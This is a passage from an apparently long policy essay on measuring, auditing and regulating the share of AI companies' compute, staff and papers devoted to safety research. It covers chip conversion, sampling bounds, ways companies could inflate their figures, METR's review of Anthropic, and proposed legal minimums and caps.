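Kahn's account also suggests measuring how often a safety team's requests for extra compute are granted. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. The Superalignment team's requests were routinely unsuccessful, and one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

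Safety teams may use a small share of a company's compute because they need little or because they can't get more. Comparing the share of requests granted to safety and capabilities teams can help show which. Suppose safety teams ask for 10,000 GPU-hours and get 4,000, while capabilities teams ask for 100,000 and get 80,000. Safety teams have about 5% of the compute in use, but the company met 40% of their requests and 80% of the capabilities teams' requests. If it had met both at the same rate, the low share would look more like a difference in need. Teams may ask for more than they need if they expect a refusal, so these rates are only a rough guide.

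### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes. This is more informative than OpenAI's pledge in one respect, because it describes how a company used its chips rather than how it planned to use them. The total excludes compute for serving customers. If Anthropic still used about 60% of its compute for research and development, as its 2025 spending suggests, safety research took about 3.6% of all its compute.

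An automated classifier probably sorted the computing jobs into categories. Outsiders would need the category definitions and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample to check the figure, according to Park's Korean summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

The correction for classifier errors in paper counts also works for compute figures if the error rates are weighted by compute. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the compute that goes to safety and wrongly labels 2% of the rest as safety. If the measured safety share is 6%, the true share is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 4.5%.

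The definition could matter even more than the errors. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and reports 6 as safety. Another 10 units go to work that benefits both safety and capabilities, such as training a model to follow instructions, which the company counts as capabilities. Counting those 10 units as safety would raise the share to 16%. If a stricter evaluator instead excluded half of the original 6 units because they also helped capabilities, the share would fall to 3%.

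A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a company might finish a big training run and leave many of its chips unused for a few days. If safety teams keep using 6 units while total research compute falls from 100 units to 60, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety research. A three-month average would be more reliable and would suit a company that sets its compute budgets quarterly.

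Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to change if companies agree to slow the development of frontier AI. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one.

Other companies don't seem to publish figures like these regularly. In November 2026, Lifland was still proposing that they start. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asked for a simpler figure, the amount of compute companies use to train each model, which they already know and could publish right away.

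### Logging the jobs

A company could calculate its safety share using the procedure Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026. It starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry includes the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Its owner, code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
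| Running models for customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training |
| Running models inside the company | The user's access key, the model, the amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Its owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs it monitored |

The log also includes transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except where the company has agreed not to keep them.

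The links between jobs are important because AI agents now start many experiments. Suppose an agent uses 200 GPU-hours to plan and launch a safety experiment that takes 1,000 GPU-hours and a capabilities experiment that takes 3,000. An evaluator would need the links to tell what the agent's 200 hours were for, and could then divide them in proportion to the experiments' GPU-hours, crediting 50 to safety. A stricter evaluator could count all 200 as capabilities, since the agent's work helped with both.

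### Converting the chips

The next step is to convert the hours into H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI also uses:

H100-hours = hours on the chip × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

Epoch AI measures a chip's speed as the number of 8-bit operations (simple calculations with low-precision numbers) it can perform each second, according to its specifications. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so an hour on it counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66 H100-hours. An hour on Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-hours.

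In Dean and Larsen's example log, one research job takes 96,000 hours on GB200s. The table adds two invented jobs and treats the GB200 job as capabilities research.

| Job | Chip | Hours | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model is honest (safety) | H100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dean and Larsen's research job (capabilities) | GB200 | 96,000 | 243,000 |
| Generating training data (capabilities) | Trainium2 | 50,000 | 33,000 |
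| Total | | 166,000 | 296,000 |

Safety has 12% of the raw hours but only 6.8% of the converted ones.

The conversion is approximate because chips rarely reach their advertised speed, and some fall further short than others. If a GB200 actually ran this research job 1.8 times as fast as an H100, safety's share would be 8.9%. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that an "operation" isn't the same on every chip. For example, FuriosaAI makes a chip whose basic operation does more computation for each piece of data than the matrix multiplication on an ordinary GPU.

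These problems matter less for trends than for comparisons between companies. A company that uses the same conversion ratios every time will see whether safety's share is rising, even if the ratios are slightly wrong, as long as its teams don't switch to very different chips.

### Classifying jobs and estimating idle chips

The company then has to decide which jobs are capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen define as anything with a positive effect on capabilities. They suggest combining AI classification with human judgment. People couldn't read every entry in a log of millions of jobs, but they may not need to, because a few jobs often use most of the compute. Suppose a company runs 10,000 research jobs in two weeks and the largest 200 use 80% of the compute. People could classify that 80% by reading those 200 entries, and a program could classify the rest.

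Jobs that run models inside the company are probably the hardest to classify, because one model can serve every team. Dean and Larsen divide these jobs between capabilities and safety. Evaluations of a model's behavior might count as safety, while a coding agent that improves a training program would count as capabilities.

Before adding everything up, the company lastly needs to estimate how much compute is idle. This includes spare chips kept ready in case others fail, chips that are out of service, and new chips not yet in use. The simplest method is to subtract the logged hours from the hours available. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, they could provide 33.6 million H100-hours. If the log contains 31.2 million, about 7% of the compute was apparently idle.

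The calculation works only if the log is complete, because a missing job looks the same as an idle chip. A better approach is to count the idle chips separately and check whether the two figures agree. Neither method shows how well the company uses its busy chips, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data still adds a full GPU-hour for every hour of the job.

### An example allocation

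This is the full breakdown for Dean and Larsen's made-up company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

The simplest way to find the share of computing power that goes to safety research is to count non-capabilities R&D as safety research. The result still depends on the denominator and on whether the count includes the safeguard classifiers.

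| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4 / 100 = 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute except idle chips | 4 / 93 = 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D compute | 4 / 68 = 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguards | All compute | 8 / 100 = 8% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguards | R&D compute and safeguards | 8 / 72 = 11.1% |

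The 5.9% figure seems the best of these for judging research priorities, because it excludes customer use and idle chips. It is also the closest in form to Anthropic's 6%, although the two could cover different work. If a quarter of the non-capabilities R&D were weather prediction, for instance, safety's share of R&D compute would be 3 out of 68, or 4.4%.

The 2% for customer use that feeds into training is partly R&D and partly customer service, because the company runs its model to answer a customer and then uses the conversation to train a better model. Dean and Larsen add this 2% to capabilities, for a total of 66%. Including it in R&D compute would lower the safety share from 5.9% to 5.7%.

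Dean and Larsen also show how the same company might divide its compute if it deliberately slowed its capabilities research. Capabilities R&D falls to 19% of all compute, non-capabilities R&D rises to 11%, and serving customers rises to 51%. Safety's share of all compute nearly triples, but its share of R&D compute increases sixfold, to 37% (11 out of 30). Most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to serving customers, so someone who saw only the 37% might greatly overestimate how much of it went to safety.

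### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute reasonably well. Epoch AI does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI. For OpenAI, it calculates how many chips the company could run on the 1.9 gigawatts of power it had at the end of 2025.

The amount of computing power that 1.9 gigawatts can support depends a lot on the type of chip. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. If all of OpenAI's chips were H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same power would run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, assuming that the chips it added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling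 at about that time. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

A second method gave a similar estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The two methods start from different data, so their results are unlikely to be this close if either method is badly wrong. Their estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, though, at 384,000 and 506,000.

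Anthropic's total is less certain. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI may be biased about a competitor. That would be about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI had, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic uses cheaper chips and that much of its growth came late in the year.

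It can also be unclear which chips to count as a company's own. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab share chips with parent companies that use AI for advertising and other business. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the compute for this may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own. If OpenAI used 4% of its compute for safety, adding the Microsoft chips that run its models to the total could lower that share to 3.2% (4 out of 125).

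An estimate of the total is most useful when the company also publishes a safety share, because together they give an amount:

safety compute = total compute × R&D share × safety's share of R&D

Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 60% were used for research and development, and 6% of those were used for safety, safety research had the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s. Uncertainty about Anthropic's power supply alone would widen this to a range of 31,000 to 59,000. The calculation also combines a total from 2025 with a safety share from July 2026, when Anthropic probably had many more chips. Still, a funder can learn more from an approximate amount than from the 6% alone. For instance, a university group with 100 H100s would have far less than 1% of Anthropic's safety compute.

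Outsiders can't estimate the safety share itself this way. Safety and capabilities experiments run on the same chips, often in the same buildings, so electricity use and spending on chips can't be used to tell them apart. If companies published the compute for each training run, as Ritchie suggests, outsiders could at least calculate a maximum for the safety share. Suppose serving customers takes 40% of a company's compute and training its released models takes 15%. Everything else, including safety research, has to fit into the remaining 45%. If the company had promised to devote half its compute to safety, these figures would show it was breaking that promise, but outsiders would still have almost no way to tell whether the true share was 2% or 20%.

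Even complete figures for these five companies would leave out safety research done elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. Universities, government institutes and nonprofits use some of the remaining compute for safety research.

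Outside evaluators who work with a company can learn more, but they can't always publish it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A detailed list of experiments might well do that, but the percentage of computing power used for safety research would help competitors much less, so companies have a weaker reason to keep that figure secret.

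## How the figures can be gamed and how to audit them

If companies regularly published the share of their compute that goes to safety research, they would have a reason to make that share look high. According to Goodhart's law, once people treat a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what it used to measure. Suppose a lab publishes 30 safety papers a year from 30 projects, and a funder starts paying for each paper. The next year, the lab publishes 60 papers from another 30 projects of the same size. The paper count used to be a fair guide to how much research the lab did, mainly because nobody had a reason to inflate it.

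How much gaming distorts a measure depends on what people gain by raising it and how easily they can raise it without changing their work. A researcher can add a sentence about safety to an abstract in a minute, while a company that moves 10,000 chips to safety experiments gives up chips it could use for other work. But compute figures are hard to fake only if someone checks the labels, because a company can easily relabel other projects as safety research.

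### Deceit and drift

Some misreporting is deliberate, as when a manager records a training run as a safety test. But a figure can rise without anyone lying. Suppose a company asks its teams to label their own projects. Clear safety projects use 4% of research compute, and projects that could honestly be labeled either way use 10%. At first, teams label half of the ambiguous work as safety, so the company reports 9%. After the chief executive praises teams that do safety research, they label 80% of it as safety, and the company reports 12%.

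Dean and Larsen expect that this could happen without explicit deception, particularly if a company uses outside compute or classifies capabilities projects as something else. They recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they do neither. They also warn that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

An auditor can look for lies by comparing records that should agree, such as a project's label and its code. Gradual drift in what counts as safety is harder to find this way, because everyone involved may believe the labels. A better test for drift is to mix some of last year's projects with this year's and have the same people classify them all without knowing which year each came from. If last year's projects now come out at 12% safety instead of 9%, the standard has loosened.

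### Inflating a paper count

A lab can split one set of experiments into several short papers. The signs are papers that appear within weeks of each other and share authors, models and data. Splitting can have innocent reasons, such as a conference's page limit, so an evaluator should group the papers by project and count the projects instead of accusing anyone.

Safety wording in abstracts is harder to spot, because most classifiers use only the title and abstract. An evaluator could classify each paper twice, once from its abstract and once from its methods and results. Suppose the abstracts suggest that 60 of a company's 200 papers were about safety last year and 90 of 200 this year, while the methods and results suggest 50 in both years. The company has probably changed how it describes its research more than what it studies.

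AI has also made papers much easier to write. In October 2026 arXiv, the largest preprint server, began limiting how many papers each person can submit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, calls it a stopgap while arXiv works out how authors should use AI tools and improves its moderation. The first three totals below come from that announcement, and the last comes from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

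| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions roughly doubled in the eight years to 2024, growing about 10% a year, and almost doubled again in the next two, growing about 40% a year. They rose another 4% in the first month of the cap, but one month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and submissions might have risen more without it.

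These totals cover every subject, and they don't show that the extra papers are bad or that anyone wrote them to inflate a count. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that people who use AI can now go from a question to a result in days, and that arXiv is limiting science to what its volunteer moderators have time for. If research has sped up that much, some of the growth is real research.

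The cap won't do much to stop an organization from inflating its paper count. It allows each person two submissions per calendar month, including rejected ones. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that large collaborations will get around it by taking turns submitting. A lab with 100 safety researchers could submit 2,400 papers a year without breaking the rule.

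The signs of padding are a sudden jump in papers per researcher together with a fall in citations or reuse per paper, relative to other papers of the same age. It also helps to check the organization's share of all papers in a field, not just its own count. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. A company whose safety papers in that category tripled over the same period would have ended with less than half its former share of the category's submissions.

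### Inflating a staff count

A company can raise its safety headcount by retitling engineers as "safety engineers" while they keep the same manager and work on the same code. To detect this, an auditor could take a random sample of the people added to the count during the year and compare their managers and work before and after they were added.

Suppose the count rises from 100 to 140. Ten of the new people came from outside, and 30 moved from other teams. The auditor looks at 15 of those 30 and finds that 12 are still doing their old jobs. This suggests that about 24 of the 30 changed only their titles, so the real increase was about 16 people, not 40.

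Companies can also raise their paper counts by giving a professor a small part-time post, or by contributing one co-author to research that a university leads, and then counting the whole paper. Fractional counting reveals most of these cases. If the number of papers with at least one company author doubles from 40 to 80 while the company's fractional credit rises only from 20 to 24, nearly all of the growth came from small contributions. A sudden widening of the gap between the two counts deserves a closer look. A large gap alone isn't suspicious, since Google DeepMind's researchers co-write many papers that people elsewhere lead. The evaluator should also divide the credit for authors with two employers, or the part-time professor's papers will count as the company's own.

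### Inflating a compute share

If the company logs its computing jobs in enough detail, an auditor can look for relabeled projects by checking for ones whose category changed while their owners, code and datasets stayed the same. The auditor should also check which models later used the results. If a project labeled as safety research produced data that went into training the next product, it probably belonged under capabilities.

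A company could also report only a favorable week. Suppose its safety share averages 6% over a quarter, with a standard deviation of one percentage point from week to week. The best of the 13 weeks will typically be about 7.7%. Anthropic's published figure covers only one week. That doesn't mean the company picked a favorable one, but readers would need the figures for other weeks to rule it out. Dean and Larsen suggest disclosing the figure every two weeks and covering the whole period since the last disclosure, so that a company couldn't choose which weeks to report.

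Moving work outside the reporting boundary is probably the most serious problem, because the records that remain can be accurate. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then moves 30 units of its capabilities research to a contractor. Its reported safety share rises from 6% to 8.6% (6 of 70 units), although it does no more safety research than before. Signs of this include a safety share that rises while the amount of safety research does not, and growing payments to contractors, cloud providers or data suppliers.

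Lifland describes two related tricks. A company could use another company's publicly available models for its own AI research, or it could have the models it serves to customers do research and then bring the results in-house. The second trick would show up in the log as serving customers. If the company has agreed not to keep transcripts, this would be especially hard to detect.

### What has happened and what people predict

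These ways of inflating papers, staff and compute are predictions based on companies' incentives, not known cases. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because few companies publish safety figures that they could inflate, and outsiders rarely see the records that would expose inflation.

The documented problems are less clear-cut. OpenAI read its 20% pledge leniently, for instance, but the original announcement allowed that reading. A company that cites a higher score on a safety benchmark may not realize that the gain came from general capability.

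In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) also found a reporting error in the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. It concluded that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

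Nothing in METR's findings suggests that Anthropic miscounted on purpose. But in a survey of 20 people, one wrong answer changes the result by five percentage points, and readers of the report couldn't have found the mistake without seeing the answers. METR expected the public version of the report to change after its review.

### What to publish and what to check

According to Lifland, an auditor of compute figures needs to check that the compute they can see is divided up as the company says, and that the company isn't using more compute elsewhere. Checking the labels in the log can't reveal compute that was never logged, so the auditor also has to compare the log with chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills.

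The company should publish the amount of each kind of work along with the total, so that people who define safety research differently can recalculate the share. The auditor should rerun the company's classifier on a random subsample of jobs and have people label the same jobs. Rerunning the classifier alone would only show whether the company reported its output correctly, because a classifier that mistakes capabilities research for safety research may well repeat the mistake. The auditor should choose the subsample after the reporting period ends, when the company can no longer tidy up the records it expects someone to read.

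Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure contain:

- an overall estimate of how the company divided its compute
- an overview of how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate
- the ratios for converting different chips into a common unit
- descriptions of a number of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used

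They also want false statements to have consequences. They would first have companies include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. Deception and drift would still be possible, but they think the requirement would probably prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board might want to be sure they weren't lying.

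Liability works best against statements that are plainly true or false, such as "no contractor did capabilities research for us this quarter." Nobody can get into trouble for a statement as vague as "we take safety seriously." Lawyers may make the disclosures as vague as the rules allow, so the rules need to specify which figures and statements a company has to give. Liability does less to prevent drift in how work is labeled, because a manager who sincerely believes a generous label isn't lying.

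### How many projects to sample

Sampling projects in proportion to compute means picking GPU-hours at random and looking up which project used each one, so larger projects are more likely to be selected. Suppose a company has 200 genuine safety projects that use 1 unit of compute each, and one mislabeled project that uses 100. If every project had the same chance of selection, a sample of 30 would include the mislabeled one only 15% of the time. Sampling by compute would almost certainly catch it, because it uses a third of the total. Splitting it into 100 small projects wouldn't help the company hide the mislabeling, since together they would still use a third of the compute.

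If a fraction p of the compute is in the wrong category, each draw has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a correctly classified project. The probability that all n draws do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest fraction that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor checks 30 projects and finds no mistakes, up to 9.5% of the compute could still be in the wrong category, because 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905.

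| Projects sampled, all correct | Most compute that could be misclassified (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a problem if 5% is misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Nearly 100% |

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of projects sampled. Halving it takes about twice as many projects, which soon requires a lot of expert time if each one takes a day to check. But the samples add up over time. A company that described 30 projects every two weeks would describe 780 in a year, and if all of them were correct, no more than about 0.4% of the year's compute in that category could be misclassified.

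If the auditor finds even one of the 30 projects in the wrong category, the best estimate is that 3.3% of the compute is misclassified, but the true figure could be as high as 14.9%.

The bound covers only the category that the auditor sampled. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of a disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute. A clean sample of 30 would mean that at least 3.6% of all compute belonged there. It would not detect capabilities research that the company had recorded as serving customers, left out of the log or moved to a contractor. The auditor would need a second sample, from the capabilities projects, to find safety research that the company had wrongly counted there, an error that would make its safety share look too low.

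The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every misclassified project. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, perhaps because the company writes the project descriptions, up to 15.8% of projects could be misclassified even when the auditor finds none in a sample of 30. Auditors should therefore read the code and talk to the researchers for at least some projects.

### Could an audit hold the error to 6%?

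Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. The estimate assumes that companies accept the stricter audits and that the audits work against a company trying to defeat them. Nobody has tested this on a real company. Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

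The meaning of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, the audit would work quite well for checking a limit on capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities take 20% of all compute, so the true figure would be at most 26%, still far below the 66% without a slowdown. But the same error would make the audit useless for checking a safety share of 4%, since the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the 6% is instead relative to each category, safety's true share would be between about 3.8% and 4.2%. Anyone using such an audit to measure safety research should ask for a separate error estimate for that category.

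### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows what outsiders can learn with generous access. METR studied how much AI had sped up the company's research, not how much of that research concerned safety, but an audit of safety research would need much of the same information.

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little compared with what Anthropic spends on research. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data.

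METR had access to results from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those results made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still make that argument. METR estimated from Anthropic's own capability index that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

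Even with the internal data, other reasonable ways to analyze it gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the rate had about doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. An audit of safety research would probably also end with a range, because people would still disagree about which projects count.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the version shared with METR was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of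 the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement wasn't false, so a law against false statements wouldn't have applied to it. A company could describe its safety research in the same way, for example by saying that safety takes "up to 10%" of its compute when it usually takes 5%. Only someone who has seen the underlying figures can point this out.

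Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from what METR published. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The redactions still kept a lot from readers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw none that would stop progress from speeding up further. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions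 and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Companies have a reason for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and says the company instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year may still hesitate to criticize it.

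The descriptions of sampled projects that Dean and Larsen want contain details a company would want to redact. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could examine all 30 projects and publish only the number that were in the wrong category, along with the definition and the safety share. Readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment, but they could calculate the 9.5% bound themselves. This works only if the company can't withhold projects from the auditor. If it refused to show 10 of the 30, the auditor shouldn't calculate a bound from only the other 20, because the company may have held back the projects that were in the wrong category.

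## Using the figures in pledges, ratings and law

How accurate a safety research figure must be depends on how people use it. A rough count is enough for a funder choosing between topics, but a regulator who fines companies for using too much compute on capabilities needs audited records of nearly all their chips.

### From grants to legal limits

Funders need the least precision. The conference tracker found 657 papers on interpretability and 9 on control. Even if it had missed nine-tenths of the control papers, interpretability would have about seven times as many, and a funder looking for neglected topics would probably still choose control over interpretability.

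Ratings need figures that mean the same thing for every company. The AI Safety Index uses a list of papers, but a rating based on compute shares would need every company to use the same denominator.

A law that requires disclosure also needs a written definition, because companies could face penalties for false figures. Companies may also have to start keeping new records. Gan points out that Anthropic, in its registration statement (a document it filed before selling shares to the public), says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's 6% figure relied on best-effort labels for one week. Disclosure can still tolerate a fairly large error if the company publishes the error, because companies don't pass or fail based on the figure.

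When a company's safety share is close to a required minimum, measurement error can make it impossible to tell whether the company has complied. For example, if the minimum is 25% and a company reports 26%, give or take three percentage points, its true share could be above or below the minimum.

A cap on capabilities compute is the hardest to audit, because the auditor has to account for all of a company's chips. Suppose a company reports 100 units of compute, with 25 for safety, 15 for capabilities and 60 for customers, but hides another 20 that it uses for capabilities. Its true safety share is 21%, not far below the reported 25%, but its true capabilities share is 29%, almost double the reported 15%.

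Compute is still easier to regulate than most other parts of AI development, partly because large amounts of it are hard to hide and easy to measure, as GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains. Lifland thinks that nearly any limit on AI research needs verified compute records, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally would fail if they could run the model on chips the auditor didn't know about.

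### What the law requires

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish system cards for their most powerful models and a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Neither law sets a minimum for safety research or makes developers report the staff, money or compute they devote to it. A company could halve its safety research and still comply with both laws, as long as it did what its framework described.

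Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. The code doesn't specify amounts, and much of this risk management is testing and security, not research.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee oversee the monitoring. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

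In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size. This list comes from the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revised version by Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer. The revised bill would therefore not require a minimum safety share.

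The same article describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator with that power would probably want compute figures, because compute is one of the few things it could limit directly.

A minimum safety share would probably need new legislation. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader of its blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that passing a new one would take too long. In the meantime, companies could agree on a share among themselves, although they might not keep to it.

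### Proposed minimum shares

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed spending at least one-third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would be comparable to spending on capabilities. This figure is a judgment about priorities, not an estimate of how much research the problem needs. The category is also broad, since research on fairness could count as ethical use.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from November, calls on companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The share would rise as models became more capable.

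The 25% comes from nuclear power. Safety often takes at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs, and ptd chose the middle of that range. The capability level comes from comparing two disasters:

1. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, caused about $700 billion in damage.
2. The 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.
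3. Five more ECI points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, so ptd assumes that they also double the danger.

Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the theft. That is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

The result depends heavily on the third step, which ptd calls simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead of every 5, the same calculation would give 238 to 248. The comparison with nuclear plants is also loose, because their safety spending pays for things like containment buildings, which are closer to an AI company's safeguards and monitoring than to its research.

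ptd doesn't think 25% would be enough. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 points, only slightly above the level at which the commitment would take effect. The main attraction of the proposal is that companies might accept it, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests much larger changes. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for capabilities, so safety would take 83% of R&D compute (25 out of 30). The 70% minimum would let companies keep earning money while they do less capabilities research. The group presents both numbers as examples and doesn't derive them.

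The proposal would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it for capabilities. Regulators could adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, then raise the minimum to about 25%. The group recommends trying a minimum of 5–20% now, partly to work out what companies should have to publish.

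### Capping capabilities compute

A cap limits capabilities research directly and lets companies decide how to use the rest of their compute. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up stronger rules.

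A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities weakens as companies buy more chips. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of a company, 66% of compute goes to capabilities. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, then after about 13 months 15% of the total would equal the amount originally used for capabilities. A cap on the amount of compute wouldn't weaken this way, but it would be harder on a small company trying to catch up.

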